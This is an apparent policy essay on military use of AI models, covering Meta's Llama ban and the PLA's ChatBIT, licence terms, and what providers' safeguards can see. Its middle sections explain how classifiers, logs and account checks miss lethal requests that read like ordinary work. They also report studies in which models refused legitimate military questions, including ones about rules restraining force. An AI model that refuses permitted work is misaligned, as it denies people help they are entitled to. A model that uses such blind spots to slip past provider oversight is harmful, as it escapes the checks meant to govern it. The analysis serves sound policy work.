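The best-known military use of Llama became public because its developers wrote a paper about it. Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* on 1 November 2024 that six Chinese researchers had used an early Llama model to build ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Two of their three institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers hoped to extend the tool to strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions.

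ChatBIT may not have been very capable. The researchers wrote that it outperformed some models that were roughly 90% as capable as ChatGPT-4, but they did not explain how they measured this or whether anyone had put the tool into service. They had added only 100,000 military dialogue records. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called this "a drop in the ocean" and questioned what it could achieve. She had an interest in playing the case down, but her point about the data seems fair. The case is good evidence that the licence did not stop PLA researchers from using Llama, but it does little to show that Llama made the PLA stronger.

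Pomfret and Pang found two other uses in academic papers. Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, which the United States has designated as having PLA ties, used Llama 2 to train airborne jamming strategies. Another paper described using Llama to process large amounts of data for police. All three groups published their work, which users with something to hide presumably wouldn't do, so the known cases are weak evidence of how common military use is.

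The ChatBIT breach would also have been awkward to prove in court. Pomfret and Pang identify the underlying model as Llama 2 13B, which they say Meta released in February 2023, but Meta released the first Llama that month and Llama 2 in July. Each generation has its own licence, so Meta would have had to establish which model the researchers used before it could say which one they had broken. Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* contains the military ban in nearly the same words as later versions.

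In response, Molly Montgomery, the company's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use of Meta's models by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy", and Meta said it took measures to prevent misuse. Montgomery's phrase "any use" means that the ban covers even harmless work such as payroll, at least for the PLA.

Meta would have had less to object to if its policy had banned only lethal uses. ChatBIT answers questions and sorts information, so its makers could have called it non-lethal with about as much justification as Google had for its labelling software in Project Maven. Meta could call the use a violation only because its policy prohibits military use in general.

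### Meta's exemption for the United States and its allies

A few days after the ChatBIT report, Meta opened Llama to US defence and national security agencies and their contractors. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) named 14 partner companies, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. The timing was probably a coincidence, since lining up 14 partners takes longer than a few days. A Meta representative told Mobile World Live that the company was also giving access to agencies and contractors in the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

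Some of the work Clegg described was mundane, such as Oracle's use of Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster. But Scale AI, a company that prepares data and models for AI customers, was adapting Llama for "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities", which is close to what ChatBIT's makers hoped to do. The wording of Meta's ban does not distinguish between Scale AI's project and ChatBIT, and the main difference between them is which army benefits.

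Meta's rule therefore came to depend on who the customer was as well as how the model was used. The policy bans military use because of "a risk of death or bodily harm", and that risk does not depend on the nationality of the army. There is still a reasonable case for the change. Clegg argued that a global standard for open models would emerge whether or not the United States took part, and that it would be better for everyone if the standard came from a country committed to transparency and international law. An American company may also prefer to help its own country's armed forces, and few of its users would be shocked. Clegg left it to governments to use the models ethically and lawfully. The Pentagon later demanded something similar from its other AI suppliers in "any lawful use" clauses.

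The Llama 4 policy, which Meta published in 2025, contains no exemption. Instead, government agencies and their partners can write to Meta about a prohibited use, and Meta considers requests case by case. Meta's FAQ explains that an electric company may not use Llama to manage a city's grid, even with government certification, but it has no entry on what "military" covers.

### Military terms in the 2026 licences

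Meta has since released open-weight models on looser terms. Fortune (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay in August 2026 presenting American open models as an answer to Chinese ones. Muse Glimmer came out the same day under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Apache 2.0 has no military clause. Muse Spark Open followed in October under a new Muse Model License. In its announcement, Meta mentions only the licence's limits on commercial use.

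The table compares the terms of five model families. The entries for DeepSeek, Gemma and Qwen come from Chae and colleagues, who collected their model data in January 2026.

| Model | Licence | Military use | Developer's remedy for a forbidden use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 (Meta) | Meta's own licence, which includes the usage policy | Banned, with exemptions on request | End the licence |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek's own licence, with a list of restricted uses | Restricted | Restrict use |
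| Gemma (Google) | Google's terms, with a prohibited-use policy | Not named | Restrict use |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Mostly Apache 2.0, with a usage policy published elsewhere | Not named, though the policy covers "high-risk use cases" | Warnings or removal |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | Apache 2.0 | Not named | None in the licence |

Chae and colleagues list military use as a separate category only for DeepSeek, but Llama's ban is at least as explicit.

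DeepSeek's restriction also covers fewer models than it appears to. DeepSeek published its R1 model under the MIT licence, which permits any use. Its distilled models, smaller models trained to imitate a larger one, come under both the MIT licence and the terms of the model they started from. Meta's military ban therefore applies to the versions built on Llama but not to those built on Apache-licensed Qwen models.

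Alibaba's Qwen accounts for 19% of the 500 most-downloaded models, but the models' Hugging Face pages do not mention Alibaba's usage policy, so many users have probably never seen it. Chae and colleagues argue that the policy would not bind users anyway, because Apache 2.0 grants broad, unconditional rights and does not allow restrictions on use. If they are right, an army can run an Apache-licensed Qwen model without breaking the licence, even for uses that Alibaba's policy prohibits. Meta would have the same problem if it tried to ban military use of Muse Glimmer.

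Licences for open models usually don't mention armed forces, partly because of what "open source" means. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, does not accept licences that discriminate against a field of activity. A licence that bans military use therefore does not meet that definition, even if people can download the model freely. Chae and colleagues found that 61% of the 500 models used permissive open-source licences.

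### Whether to keep a term that nobody can enforce

The first question that *Civil Software Licenses*, a project that drafts licences excluding military use, answers on its question-and-answer page is whether such licences are enforceable. The usual argument for keeping them is that some users would obey them. A large contractor has lawyers who read licences and customers who may ask about them. Meta's 2024 announcement permitting Lockheed Martin and other contractors to use its models is some evidence for this, because contractors willing to ignore the ban would not have needed permission.

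The terms are also easier to enforce when another company hosts the model. Most people don't have the hardware for a model as large as Muse Spark Open, which needs two top-end desktop computers even in its most convenient form, so many will pay a host such as Together AI or Fireworks AI to run it. A host can suspend a customer, much as Microsoft did, and a written ban gives it a reason to. Chae and colleagues suggest that repositories could also remove models that people have repeatedly misused. An army with its own servers would avoid these controls, but a small contractor might not.

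Chae and colleagues also argue that usage policies can establish shared standards of conduct where the law can't help. A ban at least shows engineers what the developer considers unacceptable, and it settles who is to blame. Without the ban, Montgomery would have had to tell Reuters that the PLA was free to use Llama. But a policy has to forbid something for this to work, and OpenAI's policy for gpt-oss-20b only requires users to obey the law.

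The strongest reason to drop these terms is that they restrict the wrong people. The PLA's researchers took the model without asking, while a scrupulous user, such as an army medical service that wants to translate patient records, has to ask permission or use something else. William Hannas of Georgetown's CSET told Reuters that he did not see how anyone could keep China "out of the cookie jar". He was talking about AI research in general, but his remark applies even more to a model that anyone can download.

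An unenforceable ban can also give false reassurance. A legislator who reads that Llama's licence prohibits military use might conclude that Meta is preventing it. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that governments need to pay closer attention to military uses of open-source AI because developers can do little after release.

Selective exemptions weaken the argument about norms in particular. Once Meta had exempted five allied countries, its ban amounted to an objection to certain armies rather than to using language models in war. Researchers in countries without an exemption have little reason to see that as an ethical standard they share.

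A ban seems worth keeping if the developer puts it in the licence and publishes its exemptions. Such a ban has few downsides and gives hosts and careful companies a rule to act on. A separate policy alongside an Apache licence is much harder to defend, because it probably binds nobody and leaves law-abiding users unsure which document to follow.

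## What a provider can see of how its model is used

Meta cannot see what people do with a downloaded Llama model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can check every request and answer against its usage policy, as far as the customer allows. But a request may contain no clue to how the answer will be used, and the company needs to know that to separate lethal from non-lethal uses.

### The parts of a safety stack

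Providers generally combine four kinds of safeguard. One is trained refusals, where the developer trains the model to decline certain requests. Because these refusals are part of the model, they work on every copy, but the company doesn't learn of one unless something else records it.

Classifiers are separate programs that check requests and answers in real time. *Building safeguards for Claude* explains that Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude, each prompted or trained to detect a particular kind of violation, and that several can run during one conversation. If a classifier flags a request, Anthropic can add instructions that steer Claude's answer or, in a few cases, stop it from answering. Anthropic also compares uploaded images with databases of known child abuse material. Nobody could compile such a database for targeting, because photographs of possible targets, such as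 trucks, are not forbidden in themselves.

Logs of requests and answers let staff look for patterns over days or weeks. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company normally deletes text that passes through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses to reach Claude, within 30 days. It may keep the text longer to enforce its policy. Account checks cover who the customer is and whether it keeps breaking the rules.

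The table shows what remains of each safeguard in three settings where armed forces and their contractors might use a model.

| Safeguard | Classified network | Integrator's product | No data retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Remain, though the developer may supply a version that refuses less | Remain | Remain |
| Classifiers | Depend on the contract | Work if requests pass through the provider's servers | Still run, and Anthropic keeps the results |
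| Logs | Depend on the contract. Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's prompts | Cover the integrator's traffic, often without telling its users apart | Mostly gone |
| Account checks | Show that the customer is the military, and perhaps little else | Cover the integrator, and its users only if it passes on their IDs | Remain |

The contracts for classified networks differ widely. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, as Axios reported, while Google has to adjust its settings on request. Anthropic had the weakest position of the three. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that commercial Claude has safeguards that can sometimes intervene during use, whereas Claude Gov had only the monitor whose scores Anthropic could not see.

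An integrator's product hides individual users from the model's developer. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* lets the integrator choose whether to pass on user IDs, and recommends scrambling them first to protect privacy. With scrambled IDs, Anthropic can tell that one user keeps breaking the rules, but not who that person is. The integrator could do more, such as limiting its users to a fixed set of prompts, but it would then be policing its own customers. If the integrator runs the model on the customer's systems, the requests may never reach the developer.

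Some business customers also negotiate zero data retention. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that under this arrangement the company does not store a customer's data after returning the answer, except where needed to comply with the law or combat misuse. Anthropic still keeps the classifier results. It may therefore know that a classifier flagged a request but lack the text it needs to judge whether the flag was right.

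Customers push providers for this privacy. Anthropic dropped a retention requirement for two of its most capable models after companies objected, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Customers have good reasons to want it, since prompts can contain medical records or trade secrets. But because Microsoft had promised its customers the same privacy, it could examine only its own business records when it investigated the Israeli defence ministry.

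### Six requests, two purposes

Suppose a provider has every safeguard in place and can read everything. An army and a relief agency each send it the same six requests, word for word, one for each step of the kill chain. The requests are invented, but they are ordinary office and image work.

| Step | Request | Army's purpose | Relief agency's purpose | Is the lethal purpose visible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
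| Find | List every truck in these drone images | Find vehicles to attack | Find drivers stranded by a flood | No |
| Fix | Match this photograph to the map and give the building's location | Locate a command post | Locate people trapped on a roof | No |
| Track | Put these sightings of one truck in order and summarise its route | Follow a supply truck to its depot | Trace a missing aid delivery | No |
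| Target | Rank these ten bridges by how much traffic depends on them | Choose which to destroy | Choose which to repair first | No |
| Engage | Turn this spoken order into drone instructions: fly to the second truck and release the load | Drop a bomb | Drop medicine | Partly. The provider sees a drone and a load, but not what the load is |
| Assess | Compare the images from before and after and list the damaged buildings | Decide whether to strike again | Decide where to send rescuers | No |

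Soldiers would often make the purpose clearer by using words like "target" or "enemy", which a classifier can detect. But an integrator's software may send a model only the images and a short instruction because the task needs nothing else, without anyone trying to hide the purpose.

Logs are of limited help in telling lethal from non-lethal uses. A provider that reads all six requests together can see someone looking for trucks, choosing bridges and checking for damage, but the relief agency sends the same series. Knowing who holds the account helps more than reading the requests, since it at least distinguishes an army from a charity. Armies also do disaster relief, though, and a mapping contractor may serve both armies and charities.

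Some other rules are easier to check from the request alone. A request for help designing a warhead shows the forbidden purpose, but whether a list of bridges is put to lethal use depends on what happens after the provider delivers it.

### What a detector's alarms would be worth

Even a good detector would work poorly, because strikes probably account for a small share of an armed force's requests to a model. Suppose, for illustration, that a military customer sends a million requests, of which 0.1% serve a strike, and that a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

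| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves a strike | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Serves something else | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 alarms, or about 8%, are correct. The detector rarely flags a harmless request, but there are 999 harmless requests for every one that serves a strike. At five minutes per alarm, one person would need about 900 hours, or 23 weeks of full-time work, to check them all. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) reports that the Pentagon platform has 3 million users. One request from each of them would produce almost 33,000 alarms at the same rates.

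In theory, a second check could help a lot. If reviewers were as accurate as the detector and their mistakes were unrelated to its mistakes, they would confirm 810 of the true alarms and only about 100 of the false ones, so 89% of the confirmed alarms would be right. But reviewers who read the same text as the detector lack the same information and would tend to make the same mistakes, so they need to know something extra, such as who asked and why.

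The 90% catch rate is also generous. If half of the strike requests read exactly like ordinary work, as most of those in the table do, the detector will flag that half only as often as it flags ordinary work. It would then catch about 455 of the 1,000 strike requests, and the share of its flags that are correct would fall to about 4%.

The detector's alarms are more often right where strikes are common. If 10% of the requests from a targeting cell's account serve a strike, 91% of the alarms would be right. But a provider that knows the account belongs to a targeting cell has little need for the detector.

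How much the false alarms matter depends on what an alarm does. A note in a log does the user no harm, but if each alarm blocked the answer, the model would refuse 9,990 harmless requests.

### How often models refuse military questions

Trained refusals have a similar problem, because a model has only the text it is given. Two groups of researchers have measured how models respond to military questions and got very different results.

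In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on rules that American soldiers must follow. They took passages from the Pentagon's law of war manual, Marine Corps training material on rules of engagement and the Joint Ethics Regulation, and used Claude, GPT and Gemini models to turn them into multiple-choice questions. People then compared the questions with the source texts and screened them to avoid violence, which left 519 questions in 12 categories. In one question, an attack will probably kill 15 civilians, and the model must choose the rule that decides whether it may go ahead. Another is about an ethics official's duty to report on the status of a general's financial disclosure.

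Refusals were rare. Alibaba's Qwen 3 Next 80B refused most often, on nine questions (1.7%). DeepSeek R1 refused 1.3%, and Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B refused 1.1% each. Most models refused no questions. The researchers counted any reply other than A, B or C as a refusal, so some of these may have been badly formatted answers.

Refusals were few, but Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B declined some questions about weapons control status, the orders that tell a unit when it may fire. Words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" seem to have triggered these refusals, although the screening was meant to prevent that. The questions are about rules that restrain the use of force, so refusing to answer them doesn't protect anyone.

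The models in that test date from 2025 or earlier, and most were small. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer and larger ones. US Army veterans, one of them with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions that soldiers might realistically and commonly ask and that a model might treat as unsafe. The researchers searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't", then used another model to check whether the reply was a refusal, an evasive answer or an admission of ignorance. Three judge models agreed at least 98.6% of the time.

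Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the highest refusal rate of the 31 public models, at 98.2%. The table shows the results for six other models alongside what each developer's public rules forbid.

| Model | Public rule on weapons or military use | Answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI, open-weight) | Users must obey the law | 3.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT 5.2 (OpenAI) | No weapons development or use | 4.2% | 95.2% |
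| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | None | 42.4% | 54.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus (Anthropic) | No weapons work | 39.2% | 45.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta, open-weight) | No military use | 54.3% | 42.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 (open-weight) | None | 66.7% | 25.8% |

The remaining replies were mostly evasive. Claude models also returned some blank replies, which the researchers attribute to filters outside the model.

These rates do not show how often a model would fail a soldier on a normal day, because the veterans chose questions they expected to cause trouble. The researchers also work for EdgeRunner AI, which develops military models and benefits if general-purpose ones look unsuitable. But all the models faced the same questions, so neither point explains the differences between them. The refusals did not match the companies' written rules. The OpenAI model whose policy permits any lawful use refused almost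 everything, while the Meta model whose licence bans military use answered more than half.

The two studies suggest that refusals depend heavily on how a question sounds. A model that refuses a veteran's question about terrorist tactics would presumably still rank the ten bridges. That is close to the wrong result for a company that wants to stay out of killing, because it would turn away soldiers who want to understand a threat and still help with the strike.

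Developers have responded by supplying government versions that refuse less. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* lists as one advantage that the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information". OpenAI denies ever accepting the contract wording on "minimal refusal rates" that The Intercept found, and says it does not supply the Pentagon with models whose guardrails are off. Neither statement gives a refusal rate.

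Tillipman reports that the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has drafted a clause that would forbid AI systems to refuse an analysis because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". At a July hearing in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, the government's lawyer, James Harlow, raised the concern that a new version of a model might contain hidden refusals. He said that the military can take a rifle apart to check it but cannot do that with a model. Judge Lin asked whether a shipment of drones was really so different, since it might also contain hidden software, according to Parloff (2026).

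The Pentagon already tests each new version, and it could add questions like the veterans' and compare the refusal rate with the previous version's. This would not find every hidden limit, but it would have caught a model that refuses 95% of such questions.

### Cleared staff and the provider's own classifiers

OpenAI argues that a provider can see much more if it keeps its own people and software close to the customer. Besides the safety stack and cleared engineers in its Pentagon agreement, OpenAI promises to involve cleared safety researchers and says its classifiers let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. It says other developers, by contrast, reduced their safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies, which is a fair description of Claude Gov.

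In a memo to his staff, Amodei guessed that such safeguards were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* reports his argument that a model cannot tell whether a person will review its output, or whether the data it is analysing come from Americans or were obtained with consent. Palantir had offered both companies a classifier to block certain uses, and Amodei believed that its real purpose was to placate unhappy employees.

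He was attacking a competitor that had just won the contract he lost, and the percentages are a guess. But he is right about the missing information, and a classifier that reads the same text lacks it too.

The cleared engineers are a better answer to his objection. Someone who helps connect a model to an army's planning software would probably know why the army is ranking bridges, and could check whether an officer reviews the list before anyone acts on it. That review is a property of the whole system, so an engineer can examine it once, whereas a classifier would have to guess at every request. Engineers may also learn such things through their work, without formally asking the customer. Anthropic had to ask a contractor about its model's part in an overseas operation, and Harlow told the court that no company executive had any business asking, by Parloff's account.

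How well this works depends on details OpenAI has not announced, such as how many engineers there are and which projects they may see. A security clearance does not give access to every classified project, and an engineer who sees something troubling cannot freely discuss it with colleagues who lack a clearance. In early March, OpenAI's Connie LaRossa said the terms of the safeguards were "still being negotiated", and The Decoder reports that the two sides had three months to settle them.

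Engineers who do learn the purpose of a request also have limited room to act on it. Tillipman notes that Altman told employees they "do not get to make operational decisions". If an engineer finds that an officer is using the model to choose which bridge to bomb, OpenAI's contract allows that use as long as it is lawful.

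## Other places to draw the line

OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon draws the line at legality, and the law of war lets soldiers kill enemy soldiers. Companies, legislators and campaigners have proposed eight other boundaries: human control over the use of force, tested reliability, the product's principal purpose, closeness to the strike, whether people are the target, the customer's identity, the setting, and a ban on all military use. A company could also keep the lethality line and try to fix it.

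The same four questions can test all of these lines:

- Can the provider observe a breach?
- Does the line survive repurposing, and integration into a kill chain?
- Who interprets it?
- What useful work does it forbid?

### Repairing the lethality line

A rule against uses that kill tends to miss the software that finds the target. A supplier could cover that software too by forbidding any use that foreseeably contributes to a death. Such a rule would have applied to Google's work on Project Maven from the start, because the Pentagon said in 2017 that it wanted the video labels for the campaign against Islamic State.

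The repaired rule would cover much of military logistics. It would cover Oracle's use of Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents, because an aircraft that returns to service sooner flies more missions, and in a war some of those missions kill people. For the same reason, it would cover fuel convoys, forecasts of how many shells an artillery battery will need, and arguably army medicine, since doctors send soldiers back to their units.

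The rule reaches just as far into intelligence. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) sorts military AI by its role, from systems that propose targets to those that handle office paperwork. One of its examples is Palantir's MetaConstellation, which combines satellite, radar and social media data and can alert users when a condition they have set is met. An analyst might set an alert for movement near a depot in order to bomb the depot, or to keep an aid convoy away from it. Another example is Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that claims to hold 2 billion images from Russian social media and has offered its service to Ukraine. A match could identify a dead soldier or pick out a living one to target. Both companies can foresee the deadlier use, so the rule would forbid selling either product to an army at war.

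The effect of "foreseeably" also depends on whether the supplier applies it to single requests or to whole accounts. Suppose again that 0.1% of a military customer's requests serve a strike. Few people would call that use foreseeable for any single request. But if the requests are independent, an office that sends 5,000 of them has a better than 99% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰) that at least one serves a strike. Applying the rule to accounts instead of requests would therefore change it from forbidding almost nothing to forbidding almost everything. Less-lethal weapons raise the same difficulty, because at roughly one death in 800 uses, the rate in Petersen's sample, any large police force can expect a death eventually.

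A supplier could narrow the ban to uses that "directly" or "substantially" contribute to killing. Google's 2018 principle on technology that "directly" facilitates injury drew a similar line, and people who knew the Maven work well disagreed about whether it crossed that line.

The rule also counts the deaths a use contributes to but not the deaths it prevents. Better labels might help an army kill more soldiers and fewer civilians, and an air-defence system might save a city while its debris falls on one house. A company that wants no part in any killing could accept all of these drawbacks. But it would then be refusing to support nearly everything an army at war does, and a plain ban on military use is easier to write and check.

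### Human control and tested reliability

Human control is the most popular alternative. Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat who sponsored one of the 2026 bills, said that "these life and death decisions must remain in human hands" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). The advocacy group ARI asks Congress in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) to ensure that service members hold "final decision-making authority" over such weapons. The letter also cites Vice President J.D. Vance's calls to keep these decisions in human hands, so the idea has support in both parties.

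The best argument for this line is accountability, because an officer can refuse an order or stand trial for obeying one, and a machine can't. The line also applies to the whole system, so an integrator can't get around it by splitting the work among several models.

The main weakness of requiring human approval is that a person can approve a strike without judging it. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, expects automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, to grow as terms of use become more flexible. Police have already arrested the wrong people after trusting facial recognition too much. An army could keep requiring human approval while the people giving it contribute less and less to the decisions.

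The terms are also loose. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that the Pentagon's directive requires human judgment but not manual control. A government can even define autonomy so narrowly that the limit never applies. Lundgren and Wood give the example of Britain's Ministry of Defence, which once reserved the term "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction". This let the ministry say that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them.

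Strict human control also has a military disadvantage. According to the Internet Governance Project, autonomous detection and strike systems in Ukraine have engaged targets at three to four times the usual rate, with fewer casualties. An army that requires human control over every shot may lose more of its own people, at least where the enemy is jamming its radio links.

Dario Amodei's main reason for Anthropic's weapons limit is that AI isn't reliable enough. This is a different reason for keeping people in charge, and it would no longer apply if that changed. Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026) reports that a Senate bill would similarly require human oversight and a manual override "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold".

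This line lets people with opposite views on war agree on a test, but choosing the test and the pass mark is difficult. If software had picked all 13,000 targets that the United States struck in Iran and been right 99% of the time, it would have picked 130 wrongly. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many mistakes officers would have made without the software, and on whether the 130 were empty sheds or schools. Test results also hold only for the conditions tested, so a model that passes in a desert may fail in a city.

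Someone also has to judge the test results. In remarks to The Intercept, republished by the AI Now Institute, Heidy Khlaaf said that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the risks of their own products, and called for independent assessment. The obvious independent assessor for weapons is the Pentagon's operational testing office. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang (2026), *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

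### Purpose, closeness to the strike, and people as targets

A purpose test, such as Google's 2018 principle, is appealing because a supplier can apply it before signing a contract. Google could tell what a contest for controlling drone swarms was about without reading any prompts.

But the test works only for products that have a main purpose. Wood and colleagues quote Paul Scharre, a writer on military technology, who compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, which people use for many different things. The test still helps somewhat with what a company builds on top of the model. For instance, it would rule out training a version specially for fire control but allow selling the general version to the same army.

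Policies could also consider how close an AI system's role is to the use of force, which is one factor in OpenAI's reviews of targeting systems. This fits how most people assign responsibility, since someone who hands over a loaded gun is more responsible than someone who forecasts the weather. It also lets suppliers vary their scrutiny instead of approving or refusing everything.

Software's distance from the strike is a poor measure of its influence, though. In the Maven Smart System, software that highlights images works several steps before anyone fires, yet it largely determines which images the officer considers. Software that steers a missile in its last seconds may have no effect on the choice of target. A supplier that reviewed only systems close to the strike would review the steering software and miss the image software.

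The International Committee of the Red Cross asks a different question, namely whether the weapon's targets are people. It has recommended three rules for autonomous weapons since 2021:

1. Governments should ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.
2. Governments should ban autonomous weapons that target people.
3. Governments should restrict the rest. The Red Cross suggests limiting them to objects that are military by nature, to places without civilians, and to a set area, duration and scale, with a person able to intervene and switch them off.

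The case for the ban on targeting people rests partly on the law of war. A soldier who surrenders or is badly wounded is no longer a lawful target, and a sensor may not detect the change, whereas a tank remains a military object. Many people also find it degrading for a machine to select a human being for death by matching a sensor reading, even if it selects correctly.

A ban on targeting people would still let a weapon attack trucks and kill the drivers. The restrictions in the third rule reduce that risk without removing it. The Red Cross's rules also leave out decision-support systems, because an officer chooses the target. A company could adapt the ban for its usage policy by forbidding customers to use a model to select individuals for attack. Violations would be slightly easier to spot than those of a general ban on lethal uses, since such requests often contain names, faces or phone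 numbers. But a rescue service's requests could contain the same details, because it also compiles lists of people to find.

### Law, customer and setting

The Pentagon prefers to draw the line at legality, and Pete Hegseth's January 2026 memo made "any lawful use" the standard term. The argument for this from democratic authority is good. Legality also works better than any other line when someone uses a product in a new way, because the law applies to the act, whatever tool the person used.

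A rule that allows any lawful use does very little to limit killing, because the law of war permits killing on a large scale. It also restricts little in areas where legislators haven't acted, such as the use of AI to analyse personal data that agencies buy. And the government usually interprets the law for itself, as Tillipman showed with OpenAI's contract.

Other suppliers have drawn the line by customer, as Meta did when it exempted the United States and its allies from its ban on military use. A supplier usually knows who is paying, and it can reasonably trust the army of a country with independent courts and a free press more than that of a country without them. Governments also discriminate between suppliers based on who they are. Basumallik and colleagues note that the defence act for 2026 bans DeepSeek's products from government use.

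A supplier that approves or refuses whole customers must treat an army's field hospitals and its targeting cells the same way. Customers can also get a product through another company, as the Pentagon did when it used OpenAI's models through Microsoft.

A rule can also depend on the setting, as the tear gas rule does, and outsiders can often check the setting, as the inspectors did in Ukraine. OpenAI takes a similar approach to software by keeping its Pentagon models in the cloud. But a computer's location reveals much less about its use than a gas grenade's does, because a model in the cloud can still send targets to a drone.

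### No military use at all

A policy could instead ban all military use. OpenAI had such a rule until January 2024, and Meta's Llama licences still ban military use, with some exemptions. Such a rule is easy to understand, and nobody has to trace whether a task like labelling data eventually contributes to a strike. It also spares a company the awkward position of helping an army choose targets while saying it has no part in weapons.

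A ban on military use forbids much harmless work, such as translating patient records. The boundary of "military" is also unclear, since defence agencies fund civilian research and soldiers deliver food after earthquakes. The ban may move the work to a less careful supplier without reducing it. It also doesn't cover the police, so it would not have applied to the Dallas robot.

### The lines compared

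These two tables apply the four questions, with a case for each judgement.

| Line | Can the provider observe a breach? | Does the line survive repurposing and integration? |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Rarely. Anthropic could not say whether Claude had a part in the Minab strike | Partly. Maven kept its approving officer, but the Army hopes for 1,000 decisions an hour |
| Tested reliability | In tests, yes. In the field, it was soldiers who noticed when changing weather hurt Maven's accuracy | No. Maven's first software needed a week of updates to do well on ScanEagle video |
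| Principal purpose | Yes, before signing. Google knew what the drone swarm contest was for | No. Dallas police turned a bomb-disposal robot into a weapon |
| Closeness to the strike | Not from requests. Ranking ten bridges reads the same for repair and for attack | Only if the supplier hears of each change. Maven's labels went from counts to target lists |
| People as targets | Partly. The Harpy's library of radar signals shows what it hunts | Poorly. A strike on a labelled truck also kills the driver |
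| Legality | Rarely. Microsoft had promised not to read the Israeli ministry's files | Yes. The law judged the Dallas killing, whatever the robot was for |
| Customer | Often. SpaceX checked terminals against an approved list | No. Russian units registered terminals to front men |
| Setting | Often. Starlink needs each terminal's location | Poorly for software. A drone can send its pictures to a cloud model |
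| No military use | Only on hosted models. Meta could not see ChatBIT's makers using Llama | Fairly well. ChatBIT broke the ban whatever the PLA did with it |
| Repaired lethality line | No. An army and a relief agency can send the same six requests | Yes, on paper. It would have covered Google's labels in 2017 |

| Line | Who interprets it? | What useful work does it forbid? |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | The customer. Google's contract leaves "appropriate" oversight to the Pentagon | Little, though a ship's automatic gun against missiles needs an exemption |
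| Tested reliability | Whoever sets the pass mark. Anthropic's court record contains none | Autonomous uses that might help, until a model such as Claude passes |
| Principal purpose | The supplier. Google's reviewers approved the Maven handover | Little. Google could still look for corrosion on Navy ships |
| Closeness to the strike | The supplier. OpenAI keeps its precedents inside the company | Aids that might spare civilians, as a former officer says of Maven |
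| People as targets | Governments, which have not agreed in Geneva to negotiate a ban | A Taser drone that picks its own targets, even where it would replace a gun |
| Legality | The government. OpenAI's weapons clause rests on Pentagon policy | Nothing lawful. OpenAI's policy for gpt-oss-20b only asks users to obey the law |
| Customer | The supplier, unless a government overrules it, as with Starshield | Harmless work for excluded customers, such as payroll for the PLA |
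| Setting | Sometimes outsiders. The OPCW's experts confirmed tear gas at the front | Legitimate work in the wrong place. Ukrainian units lost Starlink in Kursk |
| No military use | The supplier. OpenAI said it was unclear whether its old ban covered DARPA's security tools | A lot, including translation and paperwork that OpenAI now allows |
| Repaired lethality line | The supplier, by guessing. Google and its staff disagreed over Maven | Most work for an army at war, down to Oracle's maintenance summaries |

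No line does well on all four questions. The lines a provider can check most easily, such as the customer's identity or the setting, are only loosely related to whether anyone dies. Lines based on human control or legality are much closer to what people worry about, but the customer interprets them and the provider sees little of how they are applied.

Some lines work better together. A supplier could approve the customer at the time of sale, refuse to build products whose main purpose is to injure, and send a cleared engineer to check for human control when an integrator connects the model to a weapon or targeting system. OpenAI's principles for partners are fairly close to this. The engineer would still need to repeat the check whenever the army changed the system, which could be often, since the Maven team could set new goals every 90 days.

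### Bills in Congress

A legislature could make the decision instead of the company and the officials who buy from it. Several members of Congress, mostly Democrats, proposed this in 2026, mostly after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

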